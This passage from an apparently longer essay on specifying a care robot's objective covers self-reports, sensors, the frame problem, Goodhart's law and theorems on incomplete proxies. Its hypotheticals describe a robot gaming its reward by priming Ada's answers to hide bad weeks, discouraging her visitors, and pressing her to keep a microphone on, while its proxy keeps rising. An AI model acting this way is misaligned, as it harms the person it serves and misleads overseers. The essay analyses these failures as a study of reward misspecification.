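Narrower questions can help. In *Chronic disease onset and wellbeing development*, satisfaction with health fell by 0.383 points when a chronic disease began, about twice the 0.184-point fall in satisfaction with life. The robot could therefore ask Ada about her health, the company she has and her freedom to go out, as well as her life as a whole. If her overall score recovered but her outings did not, it would at least have a reason to ask her about them.

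### Faces and voices

A camera can watch Ada's face all day without bothering her with questions, but it is hard to infer a feeling from a facial movement. In *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019) reviewed the evidence for what they call the common view, that a scowl reliably indicates anger, a smile happiness, and so on for six emotions. At the time, Microsoft was offering software that it said could detect emotions from video of a face.

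The review draws on an analysis by Durán and Fernández-Dols that combined 47 studies with 3,599 participants. The expected facial movements appeared in an average of 19 per cent of emotional events, ranging from 15 to 25 per cent across emotions. The correlation between the strength of the expression and the measured emotion averaged 0.32. This is better than chance, but a robot that relied on these movements would miss about four in five emotional events.

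It would also raise false alarms. Most of the studies did not report how often the expected face appears when the emotion is absent, and the usefulness of the face as a signal depends heavily on that rate. Suppose Ada is sad in 100 of every 1,000 moments and frowns in 20 of those. If she also frowns in 5 per cent of the other 900 moments, because the sun is in her eyes or the crossword is hard, she frowns 45 more times, and only 31 per cent of her frowns indicate sadness. If she frowns in 1 per cent of those 900 moments, 69 per cent of her frowns indicate sadness.

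Smiles have a similar problem. A smile that also wrinkles the corners of the eyes is often taken as a sign of genuine happiness. But in a study of judo fighters who had just won their matches, only 8 of 55 smiled this way, all of them while interacting with other people. In a second study, 25 of 119 winners did. Whether fighters were interacting with an audience predicted these smiles better than how happy they said they were. Ada may likewise smile at her robot out of politeness.

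Barrett and colleagues argue that the meaning of a facial expression depends on the person and the situation, not that faces are uninformative. A later study, *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions*, supports this. Actors portrayed only three of 13 emotions with moderate consistency, and people judged the photographs differently when they knew the scene. A home robot has an advantage over the software that the review criticised, because it can observe whether Ada has just put the phone down and can learn her particular expressions. But it needs something to learn from, and if it uses her answers to questions, errors in those answers will carry over into its reading of her face.

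Voice raises the same difficulty. A flat tone may mean that Ada is sad, tired or getting a cold. The robot needs to know how often she sounds flat both when she is sad and when she is not.

### Sensors and requests

A wristband can record Ada's pulse, movement and sleep around the clock, and sensors in the flat can record when she opens the fridge or the front door. The robot must infer how she is faring from these records. A pulse of 95 might follow climbing the stairs, an argument or good news. A fall in outings from five a week to two is a more useful sign because it persists, but it could reflect sore knees, fear of ice or an absorbing new book. Nussbaum's distinction between what people do and what they are able to do also matters, because a door sensor can show that Ada stayed in but not whether she could have gone out.

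Ada's requests are the easiest signal to collect, because she makes many each day and the robot has to understand them anyway. They show what she wants at that moment, but only among the things she thinks the robot can do and she is willing to ask for. Silence is harder to interpret. If Ada never asks for help to get to the park, she may not want to go, or she may have given up after the robot twice talked her out of it.

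### Approval today and loneliness in three months

Ada's robot chooses its next action within seconds, but loneliness and lost independence develop over months. Suppose she is tired and asks the robot to tell callers that she is resting. It does so, and she thanks it. This happens most evenings. She approves of each of the robot's actions, but by spring her friends have stopped calling.

Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that large language models, the systems behind chatbots, already have this problem. Developers train them partly by asking people which of two replies they prefer, and the person choosing does not see what happens to the user a month later. This pushes models towards agreement and reassurance. In the paper's example, someone keeps asking whether a romantic interest's ambiguous messages are a good sign. The reply "They're probably just busy" is comforting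 and may be true, but weeks of such replies can delay an honest look at the situation. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Luettgau and colleagues, in which people readily followed personal advice from AI but their well-being did not improve.

Rewarding the delayed outcome instead creates a credit-assignment problem. If Ada's robot interacts with her 50 times a day, it will have acted about 4,500 times in three months, and one loneliness score at the end isn't enough to tell which of those actions mattered. Training therefore tends to follow whatever signal is frequent, which here is her thanks.

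Anderson and colleagues suggest three ways round this, each more demanding than the last. Designers could score each of a model's replies for features that psychologists associate with well-being, such as helping someone to see another person's point of view. They could train a second model to predict the eventual outcome from the early part of a conversation, and use its predictions to reward the first. Or they could collect people's later reports and favour whole conversations that led to less regret. The first two methods need checking against real outcomes, and the third is slow. With all three, designers would still have to choose which outcome to aim for.

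The paper argues for a mode that the user chooses and can overrule, but does not test one. It argues persuasively against relying on immediate approval. Its delayed measures are less reliable because they would mostly be self-reports. If Ada says in June that she is glad the robot turned her callers away, she may be saying so because she has got used to a quieter life.

### Three causes in one week

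Imagine that in one week in November the robot moves Ada's lunch earlier, the weather turns cold and wet, and an old friend of hers dies. Her mood drops from 7 to 5 out of 10, and the robot needs to know whether to move lunch back.

The death could account for the drop by itself. In *Death of a close friend*, Liu, Forbat and Anderson (2019) followed 26,515 Australians, of whom 9,586 had lost a close friend, and found that the bereaved had worse mental health and social functioning for up to four years. The weather is a less likely cause than most people would think, since a large study by Lucas and Lawless, mentioned by Kapteyn and colleagues, found no effect of weather itself on life satisfaction. It could still affect Ada if it keeps her indoors.

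Liu and colleagues could separate the effect of bereavement from other influences because they had data on thousands of people who had not lost a friend, and could weight them to match the bereaved in age, sex, personality and other characteristics. The robot can't observe how Ada would be faring if her friend were still alive. It could move lunch back and see whether she cheers up, but she might do so because the first shock of grief is passing.

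A better method would be for the robot to toss a coin every Monday to set that week's lunchtime. Over time, grief and weather would then affect both kinds of week about equally. But if her average mood varies by about 1 point from week to week for other reasons, and the new lunchtime lowers it by half a point, the robot would need about 32 weeks of each arrangement for the difference to be twice its typical error. That is more than a year of unsettled mealtimes for someone who likes a routine. The method also fails for slow effects, such as a friendship that fades because of the early lunches and does not recover in the weeks when lunch is late.

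The causes may not even be separable. Liu and colleagues found that bereaved people who were less socially active had a longer decline in health. If the earlier lunch makes Ada miss her usual meal with the neighbour, that may do little harm in an ordinary month but much more after a friend's death. There is then no good answer to how much of the two-point drop was caused by the earlier lunch. The robot should instead consider what would help her now, and restoring the shared meal is a sensible guess whatever the exact cause.

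### When the robot can raise the score directly

So far the errors have been accidental. If the robot's reward depends on Ada's answers, it also has a reason to influence them. Suppose it asks her every Sunday how satisfied she is with her life. It discovers that she gives a higher number if it first plays her favourite record and reminds her that her sister is coming. Her answer now has an extra part:

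y = y* + b + ε

The new term, b, is the boost from the robot's preparation. Suppose arranging a weekly visit from a friend would take several telephone calls and raise Ada's true satisfaction by half a point, while three minutes of preparation would raise her answer by one point. If a robot rewarded for y has time for only one, it gets more reward by preparing her.

Designers could subtract a boost that was always the same size, but the robot gains most by boosting answers selectively. If Ada would answer 6 in a good week and 4 in a bad one, and the robot adds 2 points only in bad weeks, she answers 6 every Sunday. Her daughter could not tell from the record that anything had been wrong.

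A robot can also raise the other signals without making Ada better off. A robot rewarded for smiles can tell a joke whenever the camera is on, and one rewarded for outings can open the front door itself. One rewarded for Ada's thanks can do small favours she would rather have done for herself. Ada can distort the readings too. If a low score brings a worried call from her daughter, she may learn to give high ones.

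No sharp line separates influencing Ada's answer from improving her life. Hearing about her sister's visit may cheer her up for the whole evening, which has value on any theory that values pleasure. But if the robot mentions the visit only on Sundays before the question, the timing suggests that the benefit to Ada is mostly a by-product of influencing her answer.

One remedy is to have a visiting carer, rather than the robot, ask the person how they are faring, on dates the robot does not know. The designers could use the carer's notes to check the robot but not to calculate its reward. Anderson and colleagues likewise suggest using follow-up questions for evaluation first, and for training only once somebody has validated them. If the designers then retrain the robot to improve the carer's scores, the incentive to stage the answers returns, though more slowly and with less opportunity for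 the robot to act on it.

### What measurement costs Ada

Most ways of measuring Ada's welfare better require her to give something up. Five 12-second questions a day take only a minute, but they interrupt her five times. Cameras and microphones take none of her time, but they record her undressing, arguing and crying. They also record her sister, who never agreed to it. If Ada knows the robot listens to her calls, she may stop confiding in her sister, which would reduce the closeness the microphone was meant to measure.

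Sorell and Draper list privacy among the values a care robot should respect. On an objective list theory, privacy could be part of Ada's welfare, and on a desire theory, it is part of her welfare if she wants it. The designers should therefore weigh the loss of privacy against the benefit of the information.

Anderson and colleagues face a similar objection, that following people over time would be too noisy and would encourage surveillance. They accept that measurement is difficult, and ask for collecting as little data as possible, and only from people who opt in. They add that companies already train systems on measures such as engagement, which affect people's lives without anybody auditing the results. That is a fair reply where a company already collects the data, but it does not justify putting a new microphone in Ada's bedroom.

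A reading is worth having only if it could change what the robot does. A sensor in Ada's bathroom floor that detects a fall can bring help within minutes and reveals little else about her. A microphone that estimates loneliness from her phone calls reveals a great deal, and the robot would usually respond by offering to arrange a visit, which it could do without listening. If Ada switches the microphone off, the robot will know less about her mood. If its objective counted only her measured mood, this would count as a loss, and the robot would have a reason to talk her out of it.

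## Whether the relevant factors can be listed in advance

The designers could list everything in Ada's life that bears on her welfare and have the robot look after each item, rather than rely on a single score. The list would have to include every factor that matters, and the robot would have to predict how its actions affect each one. AI researchers had trouble with this kind of prediction in the 1960s, while working on a problem unrelated to welfare.

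### Stating what stays the same

McCarthy and Hayes (1969), in *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*, wanted a program that could prove in formal logic that a plan would achieve its goal. In one example, the plan was to look up someone's number in the telephone book and dial it. Their first attempt at the proof failed because the premises didn't imply that the caller would still have his telephone after opening the book, or that the other person would still be at home. They had to add both as assumptions.

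In logic, a rule that painting a chair blue makes it blue does not imply that the chair stays in the kitchen while someone paints it. McCarthy (1987), in *The Frame Problem Today*, defined the frame problem as the problem of describing the effects of actions without having to state everything that doesn't change.

Suppose the designers describe Ada's flat with 200 facts that can change, such as whether the bedroom window is open, and give the robot 50 actions. That makes 10,000 pairs of an action and a fact. If each action changes four facts, 200 of the pairs are effects, and for each of the other 9,800 the designers have to state that the action does not change the fact. For example, they have to state that fetching a cup of tea does not open the window or unlock the front door. A formula in *Actions* (Brachman and Levesque, 2005) gives about twice as many statements, because it counts one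 for a true fact staying true and another for a false fact staying false.

### One rule for each fact

Brachman and Levesque set out a shorter method, which they credit to Ray Reiter. For each fact, the designers write down every action that makes it true and every action that makes it false, and then assume that they have missed nothing. Each fact now needs only one rule, called its successor state axiom:

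F is true after action a ⇔ a makes F true, or F was true before a and a does not make F false

The bedroom window is open after an action if the action was opening it, or if it was already open and the action was not closing it. This one rule covers fetching tea and the 47 other actions that don't affect the window. Describing the whole flat takes 200 such rules, plus 50 for when each action is possible and a few stating that actions with different names are different actions.

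With Reiter's method, programmers don't have to write out what doesn't change, at least where actions have predictable results. Other researchers have worked on chance, simultaneous actions and indirect effects, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem*, the technical problem is now "more-or-less solved". But Thielscher (1999), in *From Situation Calculus to Fluent Calculus*, says that Reiter's axioms solve the problem of representation, not that of inference. A robot that updates all 200 facts after each of the 20 steps in a plan applies 4,000 rules. A computer can do that instantly, but would have difficulty if the robot stored as many facts about the world as Ada knows.

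The assumption that the designers have missed nothing is the bigger worry for Ada. In the basic version, only actions that the designers have named can change anything. If a gust blows the window shut, the window stays open in the robot's model. The designers can add gusts to the causes, and then visitors who close windows, but they have to think of each one. They also have to choose the 200 facts, which Reiter's method does not help them do.

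### Preconditions without end

McCarthy and Hayes noticed a related difficulty with their telephone call. The page with the number may be missing, someone may have inked the number out, or the person at the other end may have fallen ill. A designer can add a condition to rule out each of these, but somebody can always add another. McCarthy later used the example of crossing a river in a rowboat. The boat needs oars and rowlocks, which must be unbroken and fit each other, and the list can still be extended. Researchers call this difficulty the qualification problem.

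A simple case is Ada's robot handing her the heart tablet at eight. This helps her if she has not already taken one, if her doctor has not changed the dose, if she is awake enough to swallow, and if the carer put the right tablet in the right compartment on Tuesday. Attaching a probability to every exception would not save the designers much work. McCarthy and Hayes objected to a similar proposal, arguing that the information needed to assign the probabilities is not ordinarily available.

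People usually assume that no exceptional condition holds unless they know otherwise, according to lecture slides from York University. A robot can imitate this with a rule that dialling a number *normally* leads to a conversation, and drop the conclusion if it learns that the line is down. Classical logic does not allow this, because adding a premise never removes a conclusion, so researchers developed "non-monotonic" logics that allow it.

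The designers still have to decide which exceptions the robot should check for. If it assumes that the front door will open and the door is stuck, it wastes a trip down the hall. If it gives Ada one tablet a day and assumes that the tablet in the compartment is the right one, and this is true 999 times in 1,000, it will give her the wrong one about every three years. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much the wrong tablet would harm her.

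### Indirect effects

Actions also have effects that nobody mentions when describing them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a robot that takes a teacup out of a cupboard. If a spoon is resting in the cup, the spoon moves too. Working out such indirect effects is called the ramification problem.

Suppose Ada is cold, and the robot moves her armchair closer to the radiator. Her blanket and glasses, which are on the chair, move with it, but her telephone stays on the side table. Although the telephone has not moved, she can no longer reach it when she sits down, which could matter a great deal after a fall. Reiter's method accounts for this change only if the designers listed moving the chair among the actions that can put the telephone out of reach.

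General rules about the flat do not always determine what an action will do. For example, one rule is that the front door cannot be open while Ada's walking frame is in its way. If the robot pulls the door, the frame may roll aside, which is an indirect effect, or the door may jam, which means a precondition for opening it was not met. Both outcomes are consistent with the rule, so to predict which will happen, the robot also needs to know about causes, such as whether the frame's brakes are on.

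### The bomb on the wagon

In *Cognitive Wheels*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett tells a story about three robots. The first, R1, learns that its spare battery is in a room with a time bomb. The battery is on a wagon, so R1 pulls the wagon out of the room. But the bomb is also on the wagon. R1 had stored that fact but did not infer that pulling the wagon would bring the bomb along.

Its designers then build R1D1, which deduces the side effects of a plan before acting on it. R1D1 has proved that pulling the wagon out will not change the colour of the walls, and is starting a proof about how often the wheels will turn, when the bomb explodes. The third robot, R2D1, can label implications as irrelevant and ignore them. It is still adding to its list of thousands of things to ignore when its bomb explodes.

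A successor state axiom would have shortened R1D1's proof about the walls, but the robot had no reason to think about the walls at all. It needed a way to skip them without examining them first. Dennett argues that better knowledge would not give it one. Even if R1D1 knew the exact probability of every effect of its action, including a probability of 0.997 that the bomb would stay on the wagon, it would still have to pick that number out of all the others before the bomb went off.

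McCarthy (1985) observed that Dennett was using "frame problem" for something more general than the original puzzle about logic. The wider problem is working out what is relevant, which depends on the job. In the encyclopedia's example, taking the cup from the cupboard is relevant for a robot making tea because it can now fill the cup, and for a robot cleaning the cupboard because the shelf underneath is now clear.

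Designers could write separate rules of relevance for each situation, but the robot would then have to recognise which situation it was in. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus thought this led to a regress, because the robot can recognise a situation only by features that are themselves relevant in some wider situation. Designers can easily stop the regress for hazards they foresee. For example, the robot can detect a heatwave by reading a thermometer every hour, and then attend to the windows. Dreyfus's argument is stronger for situations nobody planned for, because nobody will have told the robot what to look for.

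### From what changes to what matters

R1's designers knew its task was to save the battery, so they could tell that the bomb was relevant and the colour of the walls was not. The designers of Ada's robot do not have such a clear task. Suppose the robot could predict every consequence of closing her bedroom window at ten at night. Within an hour the room will be two degrees warmer, the traffic will sound quieter, the curtain will have stopped moving, and the smell of the neighbour's jasmine will have faded. Even if these predictions are all correct, they don't determine which changes are important. Two robots with different objectives could make the same predictions and make different decisions about whether to close the window.

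How much a change matters also depends on what else is happening. On a mild night, the closed window mostly affects the noise. During a heatwave, when the bedroom is 30°C and the air outside is 20°C, the closed window could endanger Ada's health. If it is 35°C outside and 27°C indoors the next afternoon, the closed window protects her from the hotter air.

Designers could give each factor a fixed number of points and add them up. With 20 yes-or-no factors, that would take only 20 numbers, but closing the window would always change the total by the same amount, whatever the weather. They could instead score every combination of factors separately. Two factors have four combinations, three have eight, and 20 have 2²⁰ = 1,048,576. A person who judged one combination a minute for eight hours a day would need almost six years, and each additional factor would double that time.

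That total exaggerates the difficulty, because most factors do not affect one another's importance. The designers could keep the 20 separate numbers and add corrections for some of the 190 possible pairs, such as a closed window and hotter air outside. But the closed window also matters less when Ada is in another room. Correcting for that involves three factors, and there are 1,140 possible groups of three. Most of these corrections would be zero, but the designers still face the relevance problem, because they have to know which combinations matter before they can fill in the rest.

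Counting how many facts an action changes, as some penalties for side effects do, requires such judgements too. The philosopher Jerry Fodor defined a "fridgeon" as any particle that exists while his fridge is switched on. When he switches it off, a vast number of particles stop being fridgeons, although little has happened. Any sensible designer would leave fridgeons out of the robot's vocabulary, but would also have to decide whether to include "the blanket is on the chair" and "Ada can reach the telephone", and the count depends on that decision.

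### Three ways to leave something out

Even if the designers write a list with help from Ada, her daughter and her doctor, the list may leave out a factor because nobody thought of it, because the robot cannot represent it, or because it does not exist yet.

Ada's neighbour glances up at her window every morning, and knocks if the curtains are still closed at nine. The neighbour has never mentioned this to anyone. The robot starts opening the curtains at eight to let in light, and every factor on the list stays the same or improves. But the open curtains no longer show that Ada is up, and if she falls on a night when the robot has broken down and left them open, the neighbour won't knock. The designers could easily have included the neighbour's habit in the robot's model if they had known about it. Talking to more of the people around Ada would leave fewer such gaps, but nobody could tell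 whether any remained.

Ada's daughter knows that her mother hates being spoken to like a patient. Suppose the robot's model contains rooms, temperatures, tablets and telephone calls, but nothing about how the robot speaks. Two evenings that differ only in how it speaks to Ada are then the same state, and a reward function that depends on the state has to give them the same score, whatever its weights. McCarthy and Hayes would say that the model is not "epistemologically adequate", because it cannot in practice express the facts that people actually have. They thought that nobody ever knows a person well enough to list his internal states.

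The designers could add a proxy for condescension, such as the number of direct orders the robot gives, but this would miss condescending questions. Enlarging the robot's vocabulary would work better. A robot built on a language model could at least store the daughter's complaint in her own words, although it would still have to recognise when it was about to say something patronising.

In the spring, Ada adopts a cat. It is good company, but it sleeps in the dark hall where she could trip over it, and it can escape through an open window. A far-sighted designer might have listed pets. Ada's dependence on the robot would have been harder to list, because there was none to observe before the robot arrived. After the robot has done all her errands for a year, she no longer knows the people in the shop, and a week without it during repairs is a serious loss.

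More careful planning cannot fully deal with new factors, so somebody has to revise the list while the robot is in use. Dennett writes that systems relying on stereotyped situations do well while the world matches their stereotypes, but when it doesn't, they cannot recover gracefully and have to wait for a designer to add a provision for the new case. This delay is a weakness of revising by hand, because Ada might trip over the cat before the designer adds a provision about it.

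### People manage without a list

Ada's Tuesday carer walks into a stuffy bedroom, notices that Ada is flushed, and opens the window. She does this without a list of 200 facts. If people can look after one another without such a list, perhaps a robot can too.

Dennett gives some support to this idea. He points out that even very intelligent people overlook obvious flaws in their plans, and suggests that they stay out of trouble by remembering other people's mistakes and checking their progress often. Dreyfus went further. Wheeler (2008) explains in *Cognition in Context* that Dreyfus blamed the frame problem partly on the assumption that intelligent behaviour depends on internal representations of the world. Rodney Brooks built robots that responded to their surroundings without a detailed internal model, though Dreyfus thought the early ones "finesse rather than solve the frame problem".

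The carer's example shows that good care does not require a complete list and that a robot can be useful without foreseeing everything, but it does not explain how to build a robot that notices the right things. When researchers excused a program's limited search by pointing out that people are limited too, Fodor similarly replied that they still had to say where the search should stop.

Unlike the robot, the carer also knows what it is like to be too hot and would be upset to find Ada ill, so she pays attention to a flushed face. The robot has only the objective its designers gave it. They might train it on thousands of examples of good care instead of writing rules, but then they would have no list to check for missing factors, such as company.

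Frequent checks help most with mistakes that show up quickly and can be undone. If the carer opens the window and the room gets hotter, she closes it. Hourly checks would not reveal a slow loss, such as Ada's friends giving up on calling.

### A short list of basic needs

The designers might also reply that they do not need to list everything, because food, warmth, medicine, physical safety and company would cover most of what can go badly wrong for Ada. Nussbaum's list, which is meant for everyone, has only ten entries.

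Broad headings help with the million combinations because many of the 20 factors were means to something else. If the objective refers to a safe bedroom temperature, the designers don't need to score the window, the curtain and the fan in every kind of weather, because the robot can predict how each will affect the temperature. Broad headings also cover some factors that nobody listed, such as the cat, since tripping over it comes under safety.

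However, the headings leave a lot open to interpretation. Someone has to decide whether the cat counts as company, and whether the robot does. If the robot counts, it can meet the need by talking to Ada all day, even if nobody visits her. Headings can also conflict, as Nussbaum's do over the icy walk. And a list of five needs doesn't cover how the robot speaks to her or who decides when she gets up.

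A short list works best as a set of minimum levels, which is how Nussbaum uses hers. The robot could act whenever the bedroom went above 28°C, Ada had eaten nothing by evening, or a week had passed without a visitor. This would catch many emergencies, and the designers could agree on it without settling what welfare is. But on most days Ada would be above every minimum, and the list would give the robot no reason to open the front door when she wanted to go to the park.

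## What happens to factors the objective leaves out

Suppose the designers accept that they cannot list everything, and give the robot an objective that covers Ada's safety and her medicine because sensors can measure both fairly well. They leave out her company and her say over her own day. If these two factors stay about where they are, as the designers may hope, Ada gains whatever the robot adds to the other two. Several mathematical results show when the omitted factors will not stay there.

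### King Midas and Goodhart's law

In the Greek story, King Midas wishes that everything he touches would turn to gold, and he starves because his food does too. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, treat the wish as incomplete, since Midas also wanted to eat but did not mention it. Russell (2014), in *Of myths and moonshine*, applies the same lesson to machines. A system whose objective depends on only some variables "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values", and people may care a great deal about one of those variables.

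A robot whose objective includes only Ada's safety and medicine has a reason to discourage her visitors, even though the objective doesn't penalize visits themselves. Visitors bring colds and leave bags on the floor, and entertaining them takes up time that the robot could spend checking the flat. Each visit it discourages makes her slightly safer, and the objective gives it no reason to stop.

Economists know a related problem as Goodhart's law. Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy in 1975, observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once somebody uses it for control. The usual wording today is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* gives the example of a university department that judges its research by counting publications. The count encourages good work at first, but then staff start publishing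 variations of the same paper, and the count keeps rising while the research gets worse.

How much harm this does depends partly on the errors in the measure. Suppose the robot compares thousands of plans for Ada's week and picks the one with the highest score, where each score is the plan's real benefit plus an error. The winning plan is probably good if huge errors are rare, but probably badly overrated if they are much more common than huge benefits. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) distinguishes a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which selecting more strictly by the measure stops helping, from a strong form, in which it makes the real outcome worse.

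### Four factors and a limited budget

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model describes each state of the world by a list of numbers, one for each factor that people care about. True utility measures how good the state is for people, and it rises whenever any factor rises. Nobody can fully specify true utility, so the designers give the robot a proxy, a simpler objective that depends on only some of the factors. Resources are limited, and raising any factor uses some of them. Each factor has a minimum value. The robot changes the state gradually within the resource limit and eventually maximizes the proxy.

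Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a system that recommends online content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but they include only the first two in the proxy because the others are harder to measure. True utility rises at first, levels off and then drops quickly. Whichever two factors the designers include, true utility eventually falls below its starting level.

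The same formulas work for Ada. Only the formulas come from the paper, and the numbers for her are invented:

True utility = safety + medicine + company + say

Proxy = safety + medicine

safety² + medicine² + company² + say² ≤ 100, with no factor below 0

Because each factor's points are squared, each further point uses more units than the last. Raising safety from 1 to 2 uses 3 of the 100 units, while raising it from 6 to 7 uses 13. Suppose Ada starts with 3 points each for safety and medicine and 6 each for company and say, which uses 90 units.

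| Safety | Medicine | Company | Say | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 18 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 6.68 | 6.68 | 2.32 | 2.32 | 13.4 | 18 |
| 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first the robot does what the designers hoped. It uses the 10 spare units to make Ada safer and more regular with her tablets, then takes away a little company and choice to improve her safety and medicine further. These early trades help her because she starts with so little safety. After the second row, each trade harms her more than it helps. By the third row she is no better off than when the robot arrived, and between the last two rows she loses her remaining 2 points of company and choice in exchange for 0.14 points of safety and medicine. The proxy rises at every step, so designers who monitor only the proxy would think the robot was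 still improving.

### Why unlisted factors fall to their floors

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's Theorem 1 applies to any proxy that leaves out some factors, varies smoothly, and rises with each factor it lists. Under such a proxy, if the robot's changes settle into a final state, every unlisted factor is at its lowest possible value in that state.

To prove this, suppose the robot has settled at (7, 7, 1, 1), with the factors in the same order as in the table. Lowering company from 1 to 0 frees one unit of resources, which is enough to raise safety from 7 to √50, or about 7.07. The new state is within the limit and has a higher proxy, so (7, 7, 1, 1) did not maximize the proxy. The same argument works whenever an unlisted factor is above its floor.

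Theorem 1 does not imply that Ada ends up worse off, because that depends on how much she cared about company and choice. Theorem 2 deals with this by adding a condition called compactness. For any level of true utility, the states that are at least that good and that the limit on resources allows, ignoring the floors, must form a compact set. Roughly, this means that if you change the world far enough in any direction, you either run out of resources or end up below that level.

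If this condition holds for every level, no incomplete proxy is safe in the long run. The robot will eventually bring true utility to or below any given level, provided that an unlisted factor has a low enough floor. If the condition fails, this outcome is not guaranteed for at least one incomplete proxy.

To see why, consider all the states where welfare is at least some level, say 18. By compactness, one of them has the highest proxy value. Lowering an unlisted factor in that state and using the freed resources to increase a listed one raises the proxy above its value in any state with welfare of 18 or more. Welfare in the new state must therefore be below 18. A robot that keeps raising the proxy will eventually push welfare below 18 and keep it there.

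Ada's example cannot show losses without limit. Since (−3)² is the same as 3², pushing her company below 0 would use resources instead of freeing them. Neth has a simpler example that can. There are two features, x and y, which might be happiness and beauty. True utility is x + y, the proxy is x alone, and the limit is:

2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20

With a floor of 0 for both x and y, the robot ends with x at about 4.25 and y at 0, so true utility is about 4.25. If the floor for y were −10, the robot would lower y to −10 to raise x from 4.25 to 4.32, and true utility would be about −5.7. A lower floor would reduce true utility further, because lowering y always lets the robot raise x a little more.

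Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also explain why true utility tends to rise before it falls. They define a factor's sensitivity as the true utility gained from a small increase in it, divided by the resources that increase uses. In Ada's example, this is 1 divided by twice the factor's value. At the start, sensitivity is 1/6 for safety and 1/12 for company, so resources do twice as much good when spent on safety. At (7, 7, 1, 1), it is 1/14 for safety and 1/2 for company, so resources would do seven times as much good if spent on company.

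Building on this, their Theorem 3 shows that if the proxy lists the factors with the highest sensitivities and the robot wastes nothing, small increases in the proxy also increase true utility. A few-week trial of Ada's robot might therefore go very well and give no hint of what would happen later. The theorem also suggests changing the proxy as sensitivities change, though someone would have to know the sensitivities to do this.

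### When a floor prevents the loss

Now suppose Ada has just come home from hospital and starts at (2, 2, 3, 3), where her true utility is 10. The robot still takes her to (7.07, 7.07, 0, 0), but this time the resulting true utility of 14.1 is an improvement.

This is the first of Neth's two objections to Theorem 2. Compactness is too weak to guarantee that the robot does harm, because it implies great harm only if the floors are low enough, and the real floors may be higher. In Ada's case, the floor at 0 stops the robot from taking any more from her, and by then she has gained more than she lost. Even so, she would have been better off if someone had stopped the robot earlier. If it uses up the spare resources before it takes anything from her company or her say, her true utility reaches 18.8 before falling to 14.1.

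One could also object to calling the result an improvement, since Ada now has no company and no say in anything. It counts as an improvement because the formula adds the factors up, so enough safety can make up for having no company. Nussbaum would reject the formula for this reason. If Ada needed at least 2 points of each factor for an adequate life, the robot would have taken away the adequate life she had when she came home from hospital.

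Neth's second objection is that compactness is also too strong, because it rules out any true utility with a lower limit. With such a limit, every state that the resources allow is at least that good. If we ignore the floors, the set of these states is unbounded, because a factor can always go lower. The set is therefore not compact, so Theorem 2's guarantee does not apply.

There is plausibly a limit to how badly Ada's life could go, but this limit would not make an incomplete proxy safe. Neth shows this by passing x + y through an S-shaped function that maps all totals to values between 0 and 1 and keeps their order. Compactness no longer holds, but the robot still raises x until y is at its floor, and the result is still worse than the best available state.

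Neth proposes two other conditions:

- **Minimal Balance.** In every feasible state where true utility is highest, at least one unlisted factor is above its floor.
- **Actual Balance.** Some unlisted factor is above its floor now, and the present state is better than every feasible state in which that factor is at its floor.

Minimal Balance holds for Ada, because her best state is (5, 5, 5, 5). By Theorem 1, the robot ends with company and say at 0, so it cannot end in her best state. It ends at 14.1 points, which is 5.9 short. Neth compares this shortfall with the welfare lost by finding out and maximising true utility. If measuring her company and her say over her day lowers Ada's welfare by 3 points through interruptions and lost privacy, a robot that measured them could bring her to 17, which is better than 14.1. If it lowers her welfare by 7 points, she would end with 13, and the incomplete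 proxy would be the better choice.

Actual Balance concerns whether Ada ends up worse off than she is now. If her company is at 0, the best the robot can do is divide the resources equally among the other three factors, which gives each about 5.77 and a total of 17.3. This is below her total of 18 at the first start, so Actual Balance holds there, and the robot must eventually leave her worse off. But 17.3 is well above her total of 10 at the second start, so Actual Balance fails there for company and, by the same calculation, for her say.

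Actual Balance guarantees a loss, but a loss can also happen without it. Ada's true utility at (3, 3, 5, 5) is 16. The condition fails there because 17.3 is higher than 16, yet the robot still ends at a utility of 14.1.

Actual Balance is easier to use than compactness because it depends only on which states are better than others, not on exact numbers. The designers could ask Ada whether her life now is better than any life she could realistically have without any company. If it is, and the model's other assumptions hold, a proxy that leaves out company will harm her in the long run. Neth finds the condition plausible because the world is already "at least somewhat well-rounded". That seems right for many older people with friends and settled habits, but less so for someone in a desperate situation. The designers also can't ask Ada about a factor nobody has thought of.

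Theorem 1 applies to some proxies that measure no part of welfare. Neth points out that the proof needs the proxy to rise with the features it lists, but those features do not have to be good in themselves. For example, the designers chose to award a point for every call Ada answers as a way to protect her friendships. If keeping up a friendship takes time that the robot could use to generate more calls, the robot will let the friendship go. The correlation between answered calls and friendship, which justified the proxy, then disappears because the robot is pursuing the proxy.

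### One wrong score in a million

The designers might instead train the robot on people's judgements until its scores are nearly always right, and test it before bringing it into Ada's home. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) examines how accurate such a robot would have to be. The paper's first model has a finite number of possible states, N, and both people and the robot score each state from 0 to 1. The robot passes the test if its score differs from the human score in at most a fraction β of the states.

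They call the robot's scores catastrophic if pursuing them with more and more power brings the expected human score down to its lowest possible value, whatever method of optimisation the robot uses. Their Theorem 4.1 covers the case where people give no state a perfect score of 1 and do not score every state the same. A catastrophic set of scores can then pass the test exactly when β is at least 1/N, meaning that the test allows at least one mistake.

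The proof changes one of the human scores, giving the worst state a 1. In the paper's example, an agent controls two switches at a railway junction, where two trains will crash if both turn.

| What the trains do | Human score | Agent's score |
|---|---|---|
| Both go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

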